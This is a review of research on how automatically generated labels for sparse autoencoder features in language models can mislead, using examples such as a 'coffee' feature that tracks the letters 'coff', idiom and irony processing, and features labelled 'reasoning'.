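Their main example is a feature in layer 18 with the label "mentions of coffee and related terms". It was active on "coffee" and "espresso" but missed some specialist words, such as "ristretto" and "crema". It was also active in German and Japanese. The researchers wrote sentences for each of Anthropic's four grades, and the feature was more active on sentences more closely related to coffee. It was active on "coffee" even in a string of nonsense words, which suggests that it responds to the word's ordinary meaning,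 whether or not anyone is using the word to convey something.

A feature in layer 29 has the label "references to coffee", but it responds to the token "coff", including in "coffin". The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. The model normally continued with "coffin", but when they suppressed the feature, it used "casket" instead. The model avoided the spelling but kept the meaning, which is strong evidence for a surface label. A feature labelled as being about Morocco also responded to "morsel" and "morals".

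Two other features, in layers 6 and 19, have the same label as the "coff" feature, but the three behaved differently. Layer 18 alone has five features with labels about coffee. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to suit each label, such as "Pinot Noir" for the one about wine and coffee and "WiFi" for the one about cafés. The table shows how strongly each feature responded to each set of terms, after rescaling. If the labels captured the differences between the features, the highest number in each column would be on the diagonal.

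| Feature's label | Terms for drinks | Terms for coffee | Terms for experiences | Terms for cafés | Terms for cultural significance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drinks, particularly wine and coffee | 0.48 | 0 | 1.12 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| Coffee and related terms | 1.89 | 2.02 | 1.45 | 2.50 | 4.16 |
| Coffee and coffee-related experiences | 3.38 | 1.81 | 0.86 | 2.43 | 2.68 |
| Cafés and coffee culture | 2.58 | 1.15 | 1.81 | 4.18 | 3.35 |
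| Coffee and its cultural significance | 0 | 1.69 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 1.09 |

This happens in two of the five columns, compared with an average of one by chance. Ten terms per label is a small sample, but that does not easily explain the last column, where the most general feature responded to the terms for cultural significance almost four times as strongly as the feature labelled "cultural significance" did.

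Some of this overlap is probably what Templeton and colleagues call feature splitting. Their smallest SAE had one San Francisco feature, the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. The pieces of a split feature may differ in ways that a labelling model doesn't detect.

The feature labelled "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" is an example of such a difference. It was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after phrases such as "cup of" and "drank", even when the next word was "poison". A better label might be "whatever somebody is drinking", because the original lists typical drinks but leaves out the position they share in the sentence.

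Grindrod found a similar omission in the automatic label for a feature from a one-layer model. The feature is slightly active on "growing" in the *Moby-Dick* phrase "growing grim about the mouth". The label describes words for physical actions and states that involve force or effort. But the feature's strongest examples include "his knees flexed", "eyes fluttered shut" and "her nostrils flared", so Grindrod thinks it responds to verbs that take body parts. A person had labelled it "physical/human-body-related verbs", which is closer to Grindrod's interpretation.

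Grindrod calls the example cherry-picked, and the Melville phrase is weak support for the new label. A language model of this kind processes text from left to right, so it has not reached "mouth" when it processes "growing". The feature is also at only 8 per cent of its maximum on "growing". The examples that activate the feature most strongly are better evidence. The labelling model is normally given these examples, so its mistake was in interpreting them.

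Ronge and colleagues could also steer Llama, but the results depended on the layer and the strength. Steering early layers tended to produce chaotic output and steering late ones did little, so they mostly steered middle layers. The right strength varied by feature. The main coffee feature worked at 2, while features for sadness and for lists needed 10 or 15 on some prompts. The table shows some of the less predictable results.

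| Feature's label | Prompt | Without steering | With steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effects of coffee on health | "My favorite drink is" | a margarita | coffee at 5, hot tea and then coffee at 6 and 8 |
| Tennis and related terms | "My favorite sport is" | baseball | soccer at 1, tennis at 2 |
| Pigeons and airborne topics | "An example for a bird is" | hummingbird | American robin at 2, 5 and 10 |

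A feature's effect also depends on context. Reducing a feature labelled "exposure to hazards or influential experiences" removed some safety advice from a passage about chemical experiments, as expected, but also removed the word "exposure" from a passage about photography.

Individual results like these call for caution. The researchers show one continuation per setting, from a fixed random seed, and a slight disturbance could change baseball to soccer. They also chose their examples to find problems, so the examples can't show how many labels are bad. They argue that even a few failures this easy to find should worry anyone who wants to use steering for safety. That seems right, because safety requires a user to trust a particular label rather than the average one.

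### Features for a single word

If labels about coffee can conceal a response to spelling, it would help to know how common such features are. In July, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, looked for the simplest kind, which respond to one word and its variants, among 3.9 million features from six models. They took the 20 tokens that activated each feature most and measured its lexical purity:

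purity = (places filled by the most frequent token) / 20

Purity ignores capitalization, so if "coffee" and "Coffee" fill 15 of the 20 places, the purity is 0.75. A single-token feature must have a purity of at least 0.6, and its second-highest activation must be no more than 70 per cent of its highest. The token must also be a complete word.

By this definition, GPT-2 Small has 364 single-token features, 91 per cent of them in its first layer. Cho and colleagues report this as 1.48 per cent, but they divide by the number of features in one layer. The share is about 0.12 per cent of all 294,912 features in the model's twelve layers. Calculated their way, the rate falls to 0.47 per cent in a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model and 0.14 per cent in a 9-billion-parameter one. It is close to zero in Llama 3.1, though partly because this detection method works badly on Llama's SAEs.

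However, the definition excludes fragments of words, so the "coff" feature would not meet it. If fragments also count, the number in GPT-2 Small rises from 364 to 4,227.

Only 64 per cent of the automatic labels for single-token features contained the word the feature responds to, although these features should be the easiest to label. Some of the other labels may have named a wider category that includes the word, which would make the feature seem to respond to more than it does.

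The researchers also removed such features one at a time and measured the change in the model's score for the word as a possible next token. In 178 of 208 layers, the score fell significantly more than when they removed comparable features of other kinds, but the effect was often small. The average change was −0.063 for ordinary nouns and −0.522 for numbers. If the scores of all other words stayed the same, these changes would lower the odds of the word by about 6 per cent and 41 per cent respectively.

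The loss also affected some models more than others. In Llama 3.1 and a DeepSeek model of the same size, the word stayed within twice its former rank in 96 to 98 per cent of cases, because other features compensated. For most of the Gemma SAEs, the figure was between 62 and 71 per cent. The gap could be due to the models or to how their SAEs were trained, since both differ. Either way, a surface label can be accurate even when removing the feature it describes has little effect on the word's rank.

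### How a wrong label gets a high score

Ronge and colleagues found a feature labelled "climate change" that was active on almost 97 per cent of tokens. A labelling model given only the passages with the strongest activations cannot detect this. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) also tested labels on random fragments of text only, rather than on a mix of random fragments and the strongest examples, and the scores were significantly lower. SAE features still scored higher than the alternatives, and the random-only test may be unfair to them because they are rarely active in any one fragment.

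Another weakness is in the passages meant to catch a wrong label. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) audited OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They drew 300 labels from the top 0.6 per cent, all scoring at least 0.8. For each label, they had a language model list words that fit it and use them in sentences, and also collected sentences that activated the neuron.

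Only 64 per cent of the words that fit a label activated the neuron, and only half of the words that activated it fit the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" responded to Wednesday but not to Thursday, and also responded in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these 300 labels, those with higher scores did not perform better, but the scores were all between 0.8 and 1, which makes any relationship harder to detect.

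Huang and colleagues explain how this happens. OpenAI's score used ten passages for each neuron, five with the strongest activations and five at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The five strong passages all contain "2000", so the label fits them. The mistake can appear only if one of the random passages contains "2001". If *p* is the share of passages that do, the chance of this is:

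1 − (1 − p)⁵ ≈ 5p

If one passage in 1,000 mentions 2001, the test has about a 0.5 per cent chance of detecting the error in a label that is wrong about half of what it covers. The label therefore gets a perfect score more than 99 times in 100.

The "coff" feature has the opposite problem, because its label covers too little. Suppose that the texts mention coffee twenty times as often as coffins, and that a tester picks ten passages at random from those that activate the feature. In about 61 per cent of such tests, none will mention coffins, and the label "references to coffee" will look correct.

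Researchers still use similar tests. *Sparse Transformer* (October 2026) describes a model designed to be easier to interpret. The researchers tested how accurately a language model could use a neuron's automatic label to tell ten passages that activated the neuron from ten that did not. The average accuracy was 87 per cent, against 61 per cent for an ordinary model that predicts text equally well. This comparison of the two models is useful, but passages that activated a neuron more strongly were more likely to be selected for the test, so the 87 per cent figure may hide the same faults in individual labels.

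Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that labels can also be too broad. They replace random negative passages with sentences similar to those that activate the feature, which they find are better at falsifying labels. They also let a label have several parts, since a feature may respond to more than one thing, and refine it repeatedly.

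Close negatives are a big improvement, but they can be close in different ways. For a coffee feature, a sentence about tea is close in topic, a sentence about a coffin is close in spelling, and "a cup of poison" is close in grammar. Each can expose a different mistake. Sentences about tea can show whether the feature responds to hot drinks in general, but not whether it responds to "coff".

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), a newer labelling method, instructs a judging model to be strict with vague labels such as "things" or "important words", and not to reward a label that describes only the topic of the whole sentence. This should make labels narrower, but a narrow label can still be wrong, and most judges would rate "references to coffee" as precise enough.

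### Networks that have learned nothing

A more basic check is to apply the same procedure to a network that has not learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this with Pythia, a series of language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on versions with random weights. Some of the random versions kept the trained lists of numbers that represent each token at the start, while others randomized these too. The team then scored automatic labels for 100 features from each SAE.

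In the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained ones. The researchers also tried a control that gave each token new random numbers every time it occurred, and its scores were close to chance.

The control suggests that an SAE can find a direction for "coffee" even in a random network because the token always has the same starting numbers, and enough of this regularity survives in later layers. The labelling model then receives a list of passages about coffee and writes "references to coffee". If the starting numbers are random too, the network has no information about what coffee is, or even that it resembles tea, so all the conventional meaning in the label comes from the labelling model.

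Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random networks when they measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. Write *p*ₜ for the share of its activity, in its strongest examples, that falls on token *t*. The spread, or entropy, is:

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

A feature that responds to only one token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In trained models, entropy rose from early layers to later ones. In random models it was generally lower and did not rise, so most of their features responded to one or a few tokens.

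SAE features in trained models can still be meaningful. A random network is very unlikely to have a feature that responds to both Greek text about the Golden Gate Bridge and a photograph of it. In the smallest Pythia models, the label scores also separated trained networks from random ones fairly well. But a high average score is not evidence of more than surface meaning if a network with random weights can match it. Evidence for a conventional label has to include a result that such a network could not produce, such as the same response to a word and its translation.

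### Labels as hypotheses

Researchers who use automatic labels can fairly reply that they never presented the labels as established facts. Templeton and colleagues compared them to helpful variable names in a program, and wrote that more work was needed to show that their interpretations captured what the features do. Ronge and colleagues cite another Anthropic paper from 2024, in which Esin Durmus and others suggest treating automatic labels only as hypotheses. Even Huang and colleagues think the labels they audited can be useful for exploring ideas about a model.

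The code-error feature shows how well this can work. The researchers first thought it was a feature for Python, then for misspellings, then for misspellings in code, and rejected each idea after a test. But a person had to think of those tests, and most of the millions of labels in a public database will never get such attention. People will still use them to search for, compare and steer features.

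A hypothesis also has to be clear enough to be proved wrong. Huang and colleagues mention the label "years between 2000 and 2003", which may or may not include 2003. "References to coffee" is even less clear, because it could describe a response to the letters in "coffee", to words for the drink in any language, or to people talking about coffee without naming it. If the label specified which of these was meant, the next researcher would know what to test.

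Ronge and colleagues start from Timo Freiesleben's definition that a part of a network represents a concept only if it responds to the concept and affects how the network uses it. They conclude that researchers should focus less on what features represent and more on what steering them reliably does, much as regulators approve a drug on evidence of its effects without understanding every mechanism. Results from Claude partly support this. When Templeton and colleagues asked the model for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball, only three of the ten most active features were among the ten that most affected the answer.

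However, researchers also have to interpret a feature's effects. If the funeral experiment had used a word with no good synonym, suppressing the "coff" feature might have changed the subject of the sentence, and the researchers could have concluded that the feature was for funerals.

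## Idioms and irony: meanings that differ from the words

People who mention coffee nearly always mean coffee, so tests of a coffee feature can hardly separate what the word stands for from what the writer means by it. Idioms and irony are better for testing because the two differ. Someone who writes "he kicked the bucket" usually means that a man died, although neither "kicked" nor "bucket" has anything to do with death. The words' ordinary meanings are also conventional, but English has a separate convention for the whole phrase that overrides them.

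With irony, no convention supplies the meaning. *Decision Biases and Intent-Irony Decoupling in Large Language Models* (Guo, Sun and Guan, 2026) uses a story about two singers, Amy and Cathy, who often sing off key during an opera. Afterwards Amy says to Cathy, "Tonight we gave a superb performance." No dictionary gives "terrible" as a meaning of "superb", and after a good show Amy could say the same sentence sincerely. Cathy has to infer Amy's meaning from the situation, as Panofsky would have to if a man lifted his hat in mockery.

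### How a model processes "kick the bucket"

Oh et al. (2025), in *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs*, took 245 idioms that also make sense literally and put them in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". A model that interprets the idiom figuratively should continue with a word like "old" or "sick", and one that interprets it literally with "angry" or "mad". To get such words for every idiom, the researchers gave a larger model two paraphrases, in this case one with "die" and one with "kick the container". For each paraphrase, they kept the 20 continuations that it made most likely relative to the other. *F* is the total probability of the figurative continuations, and *L* is that of the literal ones.

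They then disabled parts of a small Llama model one at a time. Each layer has an attention part, made up of attention heads like those in CLIP, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. To disable a part, they replaced its output, on the idiom's tokens only, with its average over all the idiom sentences. If *F* then falls, that part contributed to the figurative meaning.

Only the first four layers, numbered 0 to 3, had much effect. Disabling the attention part of layer 1 lowered *F* by 0.30 and raised *L* by 0.16. This did much less harm to the paraphrases, so the layer does something specific to idioms. Copying activity from the early MLPs and 20 attention heads in the idiom sentence into the "container" sentence raised *F* by 0.17 and lowered *L* by 0.29 on average, while copying from random parts changed almost nothing. The standard deviations were 0.49 and 0.58, so the effect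 must have varied widely between idioms.

The literal meaning still affects the model's prediction. By the time the model reaches "because", its activity is closer to the figurative paraphrase than to the literal one. But the final prediction also draws directly on the idiom's tokens, and this direct route carries mostly the literal meaning. When the researchers left "because" alone and replaced the idiom's activity with that of "die", *L* fell by as much as 0.25. When they used "kick the container" instead, *F* fell by at most 0.10. Three other models gave similar results.

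The results for idioms in context are the most useful for labelling. After "The vending machine ate his coins", "kicked the bucket" is probably literal. Yet disabling the MLP in layer 1 still lowered *F* by 0.33, so the model had begun to retrieve the figurative meaning even though the context ruled it out. Attention in layers 3 to 7 then moved the model towards the literal reading. A feature for death in layer 1 might therefore respond to the phrase whatever the writer meant. One in layer 10 could have taken the context into account, so the same label could be right for only one of the two features.

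Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, controlled the wording more closely, though with only eight idioms and one model, the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2. He compared "He kicked the bucket" with "He died" and with near-copies such as "He booted the bucket" and "He kicked the pail". In the example he plots, the model's activity on "That was a piece of cake" reaches a similarity of about 0.6 with "That was easy" by layer 4. For "a slice of cake" and other near-copies, the similarity stays below about 0.45. "A slice of cake" and "a piece of cake" literally mean the same thing, so the gap is good evidence that the model has learned the idiom's conventional meaning.

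One attention head contributed to six of the eight idioms, but Gomes found that it has no general direction for idioms, so labelling it "idioms" would be misleading. How strongly a head connects two words depends on the product of two lists of numbers, one for each word. The product was 72 for "bucket" and "kicked", but only 10 for "bucket" and "missed", which came from "missed the boat". When Gomes replaced "bucket" with "buckets" or "pail", the product with "kicked" fell only to 66 on average. The head connects "kicked" with any word similar to "bucket", and other parts of the model have to determine whether the phrase is the idiom.

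The two studies show that these models represent the conventional meaning of an idiom, and they show roughly where that meaning appears. This makes a conventional label plausible for some feature, but neither study looked for a single feature that represents death, so they don't confirm the label for any particular one.

Metaphors are a less clear-cut case. Li, Andersen and Lewis (2026), in *The Geometry of Metaphor*, had models label sentences such as "The skin is dry" and "The wit is dry" as "literal" or "metaphoric". They then looked for a small group of directions in the model's activity at the full stop that would flip the label when they swapped the activity along those directions between the two kinds of sentence. In a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, swapping 16 dimensions flipped 79 per cent of the answers. The directions can't just represent the word "dry", because it appears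 in both sentences. But the nouns differ, and wit is abstract while skin is not, so the directions might represent a physical adjective beside an abstract noun. "Dry wit" is also a stock phrase, so even a perfect result for it would concern a conventional meaning.

### Irony and implied meaning

There is much less evidence on irony inside language models, and most of it does not rule out cues as the explanation. In *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation*, Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2026) steered four models towards idiom, metaphor, irony and sarcasm in up to six languages. For each figure of speech, they averaged a model's activity on up to 500 examples and subtracted its average activity on literal image captions. They added the resulting direction to the model's activity while it continued another caption, then had a second model judge whether the text contained the intended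 figure.

The metaphor direction raised the share of metaphorical texts among one Qwen model's English continuations from 35.2 to 64.8 per cent. The irony direction raised the share of ironic texts from 0.2 to 2.8 per cent (from 1 to 14 out of 500), and the sarcasm direction had no effect. Across all models and languages, the increase was statistically significant in 88 per cent of cases for metaphor, 58 per cent for irony and 38 per cent for sarcasm.

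Random directions had little effect, so the increases don't come merely from disturbing the model. But ironic remarks differ from image captions in other ways, such as containing opinions, complaints and exclamation marks, and the direction could reflect any of these. When Liu and colleagues replaced the captions with literal examples from the same sources as the figurative ones, the average gain across all figures of speech remained positive. They acknowledge that their directions may still reflect genre, register and wording.

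Directions from one language also worked in others, so they probably don't represent only particular words. They could still represent punctuation or a sarcastic tone, which many languages share. In one steered text, a woman on the phone says "Great", says how much she loves something, and puts "urgent" in scare quotes. The text is ironic but also full of typical sarcastic phrasing, so it doesn't show whether the direction represents irony or that phrasing.

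Research on sarcasm detection also suggests that models can rely on incidental cues. Mahato, Mishra and Ghosh (2026), in *LLMs in Sarcasm Detection?*, found that models detected sarcasm almost perfectly in synthetic text but did no better than chance on human speech. After examining the models' internal activity and intervening in it, they concluded that the models were using statistical signs of machine-written text. A feature labelled "sarcasm" on the basis of such a dataset might therefore be a feature for machine-written text. The speaker's identity can also be a cue. According to *Conditional Information Bottleneck for Multimodal Fusion* (2025), most models detect sarcasm better when the input includes which character is talking.

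Whether a question is rhetorical also depends on what the speaker is using it to do. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained probes, simple classifiers of a model's internal activity, to distinguish rhetorical questions from genuine ones on Twitter and Reddit. They measured how often a probe scored a random rhetorical question higher than a random genuine one, where guessing would give 0.5. Probes trained on one site reached about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, which looks like evidence of a shared direction for rhetorical questions.

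But when Yao and colleagues applied probes from both sites to the same questions, the overlap between the questions each ranked highest was often below 0.2. At an overlap of 0.2, two lists of 100 share only about 33 questions. Some probes responded most to questions within a long argument, and others to the grammar of the question itself. A label such as "rhetorical question" would fit both kinds on average but describe neither very well. The wording of the questions also varied with their purpose, so the probes could rely on typical phrasing.

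Jang and Frassinelli (2025) point out in *The Difficult Case of Intended and Perceived Sarcasm* that outsiders, not the speakers, have labelled the great majority of sarcasm datasets. They used a collection of 7,036 remarks that both the speakers and four to six observers had rated from 1 (not at all sarcastic) to 6 (completely sarcastic). In one case, the speaker replies "That's cool to hear!" to a friend who once lived in Japan and keeps explaining how people eat there. Observers rated this 6, but the speaker rated it 1. A feature that matches the observers' ratings tracks how people usually take such a remark, which is closer to conventional meaning. To support a contextual label, researchers need to know what the speaker intended.

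Guo and colleagues studied only models' answers, not their internal activity, but the study's design is the best available for testing an irony feature. They wrote 14 versions of each of ten stories. In most versions, the final remark stays the same, and only the situation makes it sincere, ironic or a lie. Other versions keep the situation the same and add a cue, such as quotation marks around "superb". Ten models and 300 people rated how ironic each remark was.

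Quotation marks made both people and models more likely to label the remark ironic, though the models were already near the maximum. When Amy instead lies to a strict director, saying the performance was superb because she doesn't want the blame, her words clash with the facts as much as before, but she wants to be believed. This lowered the odds that people would label the remark ironic by about 89 per cent, and the odds that models would do so by only about 56 per cent. The models identified what Amy wanted the director to think even more readily than people did, yet they seem to have judged irony mainly by the clash between her words and the situation. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

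Researchers could record a feature's activity on these stories. A feature that is equally active for the joke to Cathy and the lie to the director should have the label "words that clash with the facts", even if all its top passages are ironic. An irony label should also specify whether it covers the presence of irony or the meaning the speaker intends. *Figurative Language in Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2021) tests models on these two separately. In the opera story, one feature might respond to Amy's irony and another to her opinion that the singing was bad.

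### A feature labelled "death"

Suppose a feature is most active on obituaries and war reports, and a labelling model gives it the label "death". The table shows the predictions of three labels that are more exact, with 1 for active and 0 for inactive.

| Passage | The word "die" and its forms (surface) | Words and phrases that stand for death (conventional) | Someone is conveying that a person has died or is dying (contextual) |
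|---|---|---|---|
| "He died." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "He kicked the bucket." | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| "He kicked the bucket over." | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A man in a hammock, cold drink in hand, tells a friend, "I'm dying here." | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| An injured climber says into a radio, "I'm dying here." | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A surgeon comes out to the family and says only, "I'm so sorry." | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An idiom can distinguish the surface label from the conventional and contextual ones. If a feature that is active on the word "die" is inactive on "He kicked the bucket", researchers should label it as a feature for the word, even if many of its top passages are obituaries. If it is active on the idiom, they should also test "bought the farm" and "pushing up daisies", because the feature could respond only to the word "die" and that one idiom.

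The sentence about the overturned bucket can test whether a feature represents the idiom, but the result depends on where the researchers measure the activation. When a language model reaches "bucket", it has not yet processed "over", so its activity on "bucket" must be the same in both sentences. If the researchers take the highest activation anywhere in the passage, a feature that correctly represents the idiom will seem to respond to the literal meaning as well. They should measure at the full stop instead. If the feature is still active there after "over", it probably responds to the words "kicked" and "bucket", regardless of what they mean together.

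The hammock example separates the conventional label from the contextual one, but it is not enough on its own. A feature might be inactive on "I'm dying here" in any context, because the phrase is a stock exaggeration or because it is in the first person and present tense, unlike the two sentences about a man who has died. The climber says the same words, so a feature that is active for him and inactive for the man in the hammock must depend on the situation. It could still depend only on cues such as hammocks and cold drinks, which rarely appear in reports of deaths. The researchers should therefore swap the settings, giving the same words to a man having a heart attack in his hammock and to a hospital patient eating ice cream an hour before going home.

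A real feature would probably give less tidy results. If its activation were 8 for the climber, 5 for the man in the hammock and 0 for the surgeon, the situation would clearly affect the activation somewhat, but the feature would still activate only when the text contained a word or phrase for death. The best label would be the conventional one, with a note that the feature activates more weakly when the speaker is joking.

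## Features labelled "reasoning"

A text can contain reasoning without the words that usually go with it, just as the surgeon's "I'm so sorry" conveys a death without naming it. The words can also appear without the reasoning. Both problems are acute for reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out long step-by-step working before they answer. These models use certain words heavily; DeepSeek-R1, for example, constantly writes "wait", "maybe" and "but".

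### How researchers choose candidates

Researchers usually find candidate features by contrast. They run a model on step-by-step solutions and on other text, note each feature's highest activation in every passage, and keep the features for which the two sets differ most. A common measure is Cohen's *d*:

d = (ā_R − ā_N) / s

Here ā_R and ā_N are the average activations on reasoning and other text, and *s* is the typical spread within each set. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 on the word "wait" and 0 on everything else. If the word occurs in 30 per cent of the reasoning passages and 2 per cent of the others, the averages are 3 and 0.2, the spread is about 3.4, and *d* is 0.83. Statisticians call anything above 0.8 a large effect, so a feature for one word would look like a strong candidate reasoning feature. A feature for "let" could also qualify, because solutions often contain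 "let x be" and "let me check".

The contrast can also pick up a difference in topic. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes two features that stood out in a similar comparison. One responds to mathematical symbols, and the other to words such as "think", "remember" and "must", along with some common function words. The paper does not claim that either feature causes reasoning.

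### Ten words and 46 features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, deliberately start from such words. They compared R1's working with formal solutions to the same problems and chose ten words that are much more frequent in the working. Because both sets of texts cover the same problems, the comparison does not favour mathematical vocabulary. They hypothesise that these words mark where the model hesitates, reconsiders or tries something else.

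They then scored the features of an SAE with 65,536 of them, trained on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that DeepSeek had taught to reason like R1. Write *r* for a feature's share of all SAE activity near the ten words, from two tokens before to three tokens after, and *o* for its share everywhere else. Then:

ReasonScore = r × H^0.7 − o

*H* measures how evenly the feature's activity is spread over the ten words, from 0 for a single word to 1 for all ten equally. A feature that responds only to "wait" therefore scores badly, but one that responds to hesitant words in general can score well whether or not the text contains reasoning. Galichin and colleagues read examples for the 200 highest-scoring features and kept 46 that seemed to represent uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

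Next they steered the model by raising features. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of these features and, in brackets, the average length of the working in thousands of tokens. MATH-500 and AIME are mathematics tests, and GPQA Diamond is a science test.

| Feature raised | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 (3.9) | 53.3 (12.4) | 50.0 (7.9) |
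| 4395 | 95.4 (4.1) | 56.7 (14.7) | 52.0 (8.5) |
| 16778 | 94.0 (4.7) | 56.7 (14.1) | 51.0 (9.0) |
| 61104 | 95.0 (3.6) | 66.7 (12.0) | 53.0 (7.5) |
| 3942 | 93.0 (3.4) | 56.7 (11.1) | 46.5 (6.7) |

The paper's abstract reports a gain of 2.2 per cent and a 20.5 per cent increase in the length of the model's working. Both figures are from MATH-500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 produced the 2.2 per cent gain with working only about 5 per cent longer, while feature 16778 produced the 20.5 per cent increase in length with a gain of 0.8 points. Feature 61104 improved all three scores while slightly shortening the working, so its gains didn't simply come from longer working.

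The gains are small, though. On MATH-500, a gain of 2.2 points is 11 problems out of 500, and Galichin and colleagues had picked most of the features for this round because they had already raised scores on that test. Of all 46 features, nine had raised the score by at least half a point and eight had lowered it by up to 4 points. The other two tests are fairer, but AIME has only 30 problems, so its largest gain is just four more correct answers.

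Their other main result is that the features appear only in reasoning models. They trained an SAE on the ordinary Llama model, then trained it further on the reasoning model, on reasoning text, or on both. They counted a feature as present if some direction in the new SAE was close enough to the feature's original direction. None of the 46 features was present before the further training, and none appeared with the reasoning model and ordinary text. With the ordinary model and reasoning text, 4 per cent appeared. With both the reasoning model and reasoning text, 60 or 51 per cent appeared, depending on the order of training.

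This is the paper's best evidence against a plain surface label. The ordinary model processed the same "wait" and "maybe", so a feature that merely detected those words should have appeared there too, unless the later training had changed its direction. It is weaker evidence for "reasoning", because the feature might instead help the reasoning model produce "wait" at the right points, and such a feature would also be absent from a model that doesn't regularly produce the word.

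### Inserting the words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) are much more sceptical in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* They count a feature as a reasoning feature only if it is active on text that involves reasoning, inactive on text that only borrows its phrases, and stable when the wording of the reasoning changes. In this report's terms, they require evidence for a contextual label.

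They ran 22 configurations. The 14 main ones pair each of seven choices of model and layer with each of two collections of reasoning text, one of hard mathematics problems (s1K) and one of general questions. Six more use other models, and two rank the features by measures other than Cohen's *d*. In each, they took up to 100 features that best separated reasoning text from ordinary web text.

In their first test, token injection, they found the words that most activated each feature and inserted a few, typically three, into 64-token web passages. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, such as putting them at the front or scattering them, and counted whichever had the strongest effect. The table shows how many features per 100 fell into each class in five configurations, including the two extremes of the main 14.

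| Model and layer | Reasoning text | Large effect (*d* ≥ 0.8) | Medium (0.5–0.8) | Small (0.2–0.5) | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, layer 22 | mathematics | 63 | 9 | 18 | 10 |
| Gemma 3 12B, layer 22 | mathematics | 23 | 6 | 16 | 55 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 8B, layer 19 | general | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | general | 1 | 7 | 35 | 57 |

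In the main configurations, the inserted words triggered between 45 and 90 per cent of the features. Across all 22 configurations, the range is 43 to 96 per cent. These totals include small effects. If activations followed a bell curve, a *d* of 0.2 would mean that a passage with the words activated the feature more strongly than one without them only about 56 per cent of the time, against 71 per cent for a *d* of 0.8. Counting only large effects, the range for the main configurations is 23 to 66 per cent. That is still a lot of features responding strongly to a few inserted words, but in the Gemma 2 models hardly any features show a large effect.

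### Counterexamples for the rest

The words alone had a negligible effect on the remaining features, so Ma and colleagues used Gemini 3 Pro to look for subtler patterns. For each feature, Gemini read the strongest examples, generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects, and wrote two kinds of test passage: text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis, and paraphrases of the reasoning examples in a different style. A passage without reasoning counted against the feature if it reached half of the highest activation on the reasoning examples, and a paraphrase did if it stayed below a twentieth of that activation. Gemini had up to ten rounds to find three passages of each kind that counted against the feature.

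None of the 248 features tested this way in the main configurations passed. One was active on a passage about subtracting 4 stickers from 7, which began "Initially, I need to examine the provided numbers". It was inactive on an impersonal paraphrase of the same subtraction, but active on a first-person account of stocking a break room with coffee "effectively" and "comprehensively". A label such as "first-person reports of doing something methodically" fits it much better than "reasoning".

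Other counterexamples are less convincing. One feature was active on advice telling hikers what they first need to do, and then must do, to cross a mountain pass safely. Ma and colleagues count this as text without reasoning, but working out steps towards a goal is reasoning by many definitions. Some paraphrases also lose the reasoning they are meant to keep. One apparently replaces a worked calculation of 63 times 400 with just a remark that patterns and shortcuts make large multiplications easier.

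Gemini also judged the outcome. A search that continues until it finds three exceptions of each kind will probably find them for many good labels too. Running the same test on a feature with an uncontroversial label, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, would help show whether any feature can pass.

The steering study is too small to support firm conclusions. Ma and colleagues raised three features in Gemma 3 12B. Scores on AIME went from 26.7 per cent to 20.0, 10.0 and 26.7, and scores on GPQA Diamond from 37.9 per cent to 13.6, 20.2 and 33.3. Ma and colleagues call these changes minimal in the abstract, but two of the GPQA scores are below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options. Steering had probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, so the results provide little evidence about what the features represent.

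### Why sparsity favours simple cues

Ma and colleagues also offer a mathematical reason to expect features for words. Suppose the model's activity during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue such as "wait", which always lies along the same direction with strength *a*. The other is everything else about the reasoning, which varies between passages and is spread evenly over *n* directions, with total strength *b*. Suppose too that the SAE already has the right directions and only has to choose activations that minimise the squared error plus λ times the sum of the activations.

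The best solution shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any smaller than λ/2 to zero. The cue keeps an activation of a − λ/2. But the other components are each typically about b/√n in size, so when *n* is large almost all of them fall below the threshold.

If a = b = 1 and λ = 0.5, both parts are equally strong and the threshold is 0.25. The cue's activation is 0.75, so the SAE preserves 56 per cent of the cue's squared strength. If the rest is spread over 100 directions, each component is typically about 0.1, and the SAE preserves about 0.2 per cent of the rest's squared strength. With only 4 directions, it would preserve 42 per cent.

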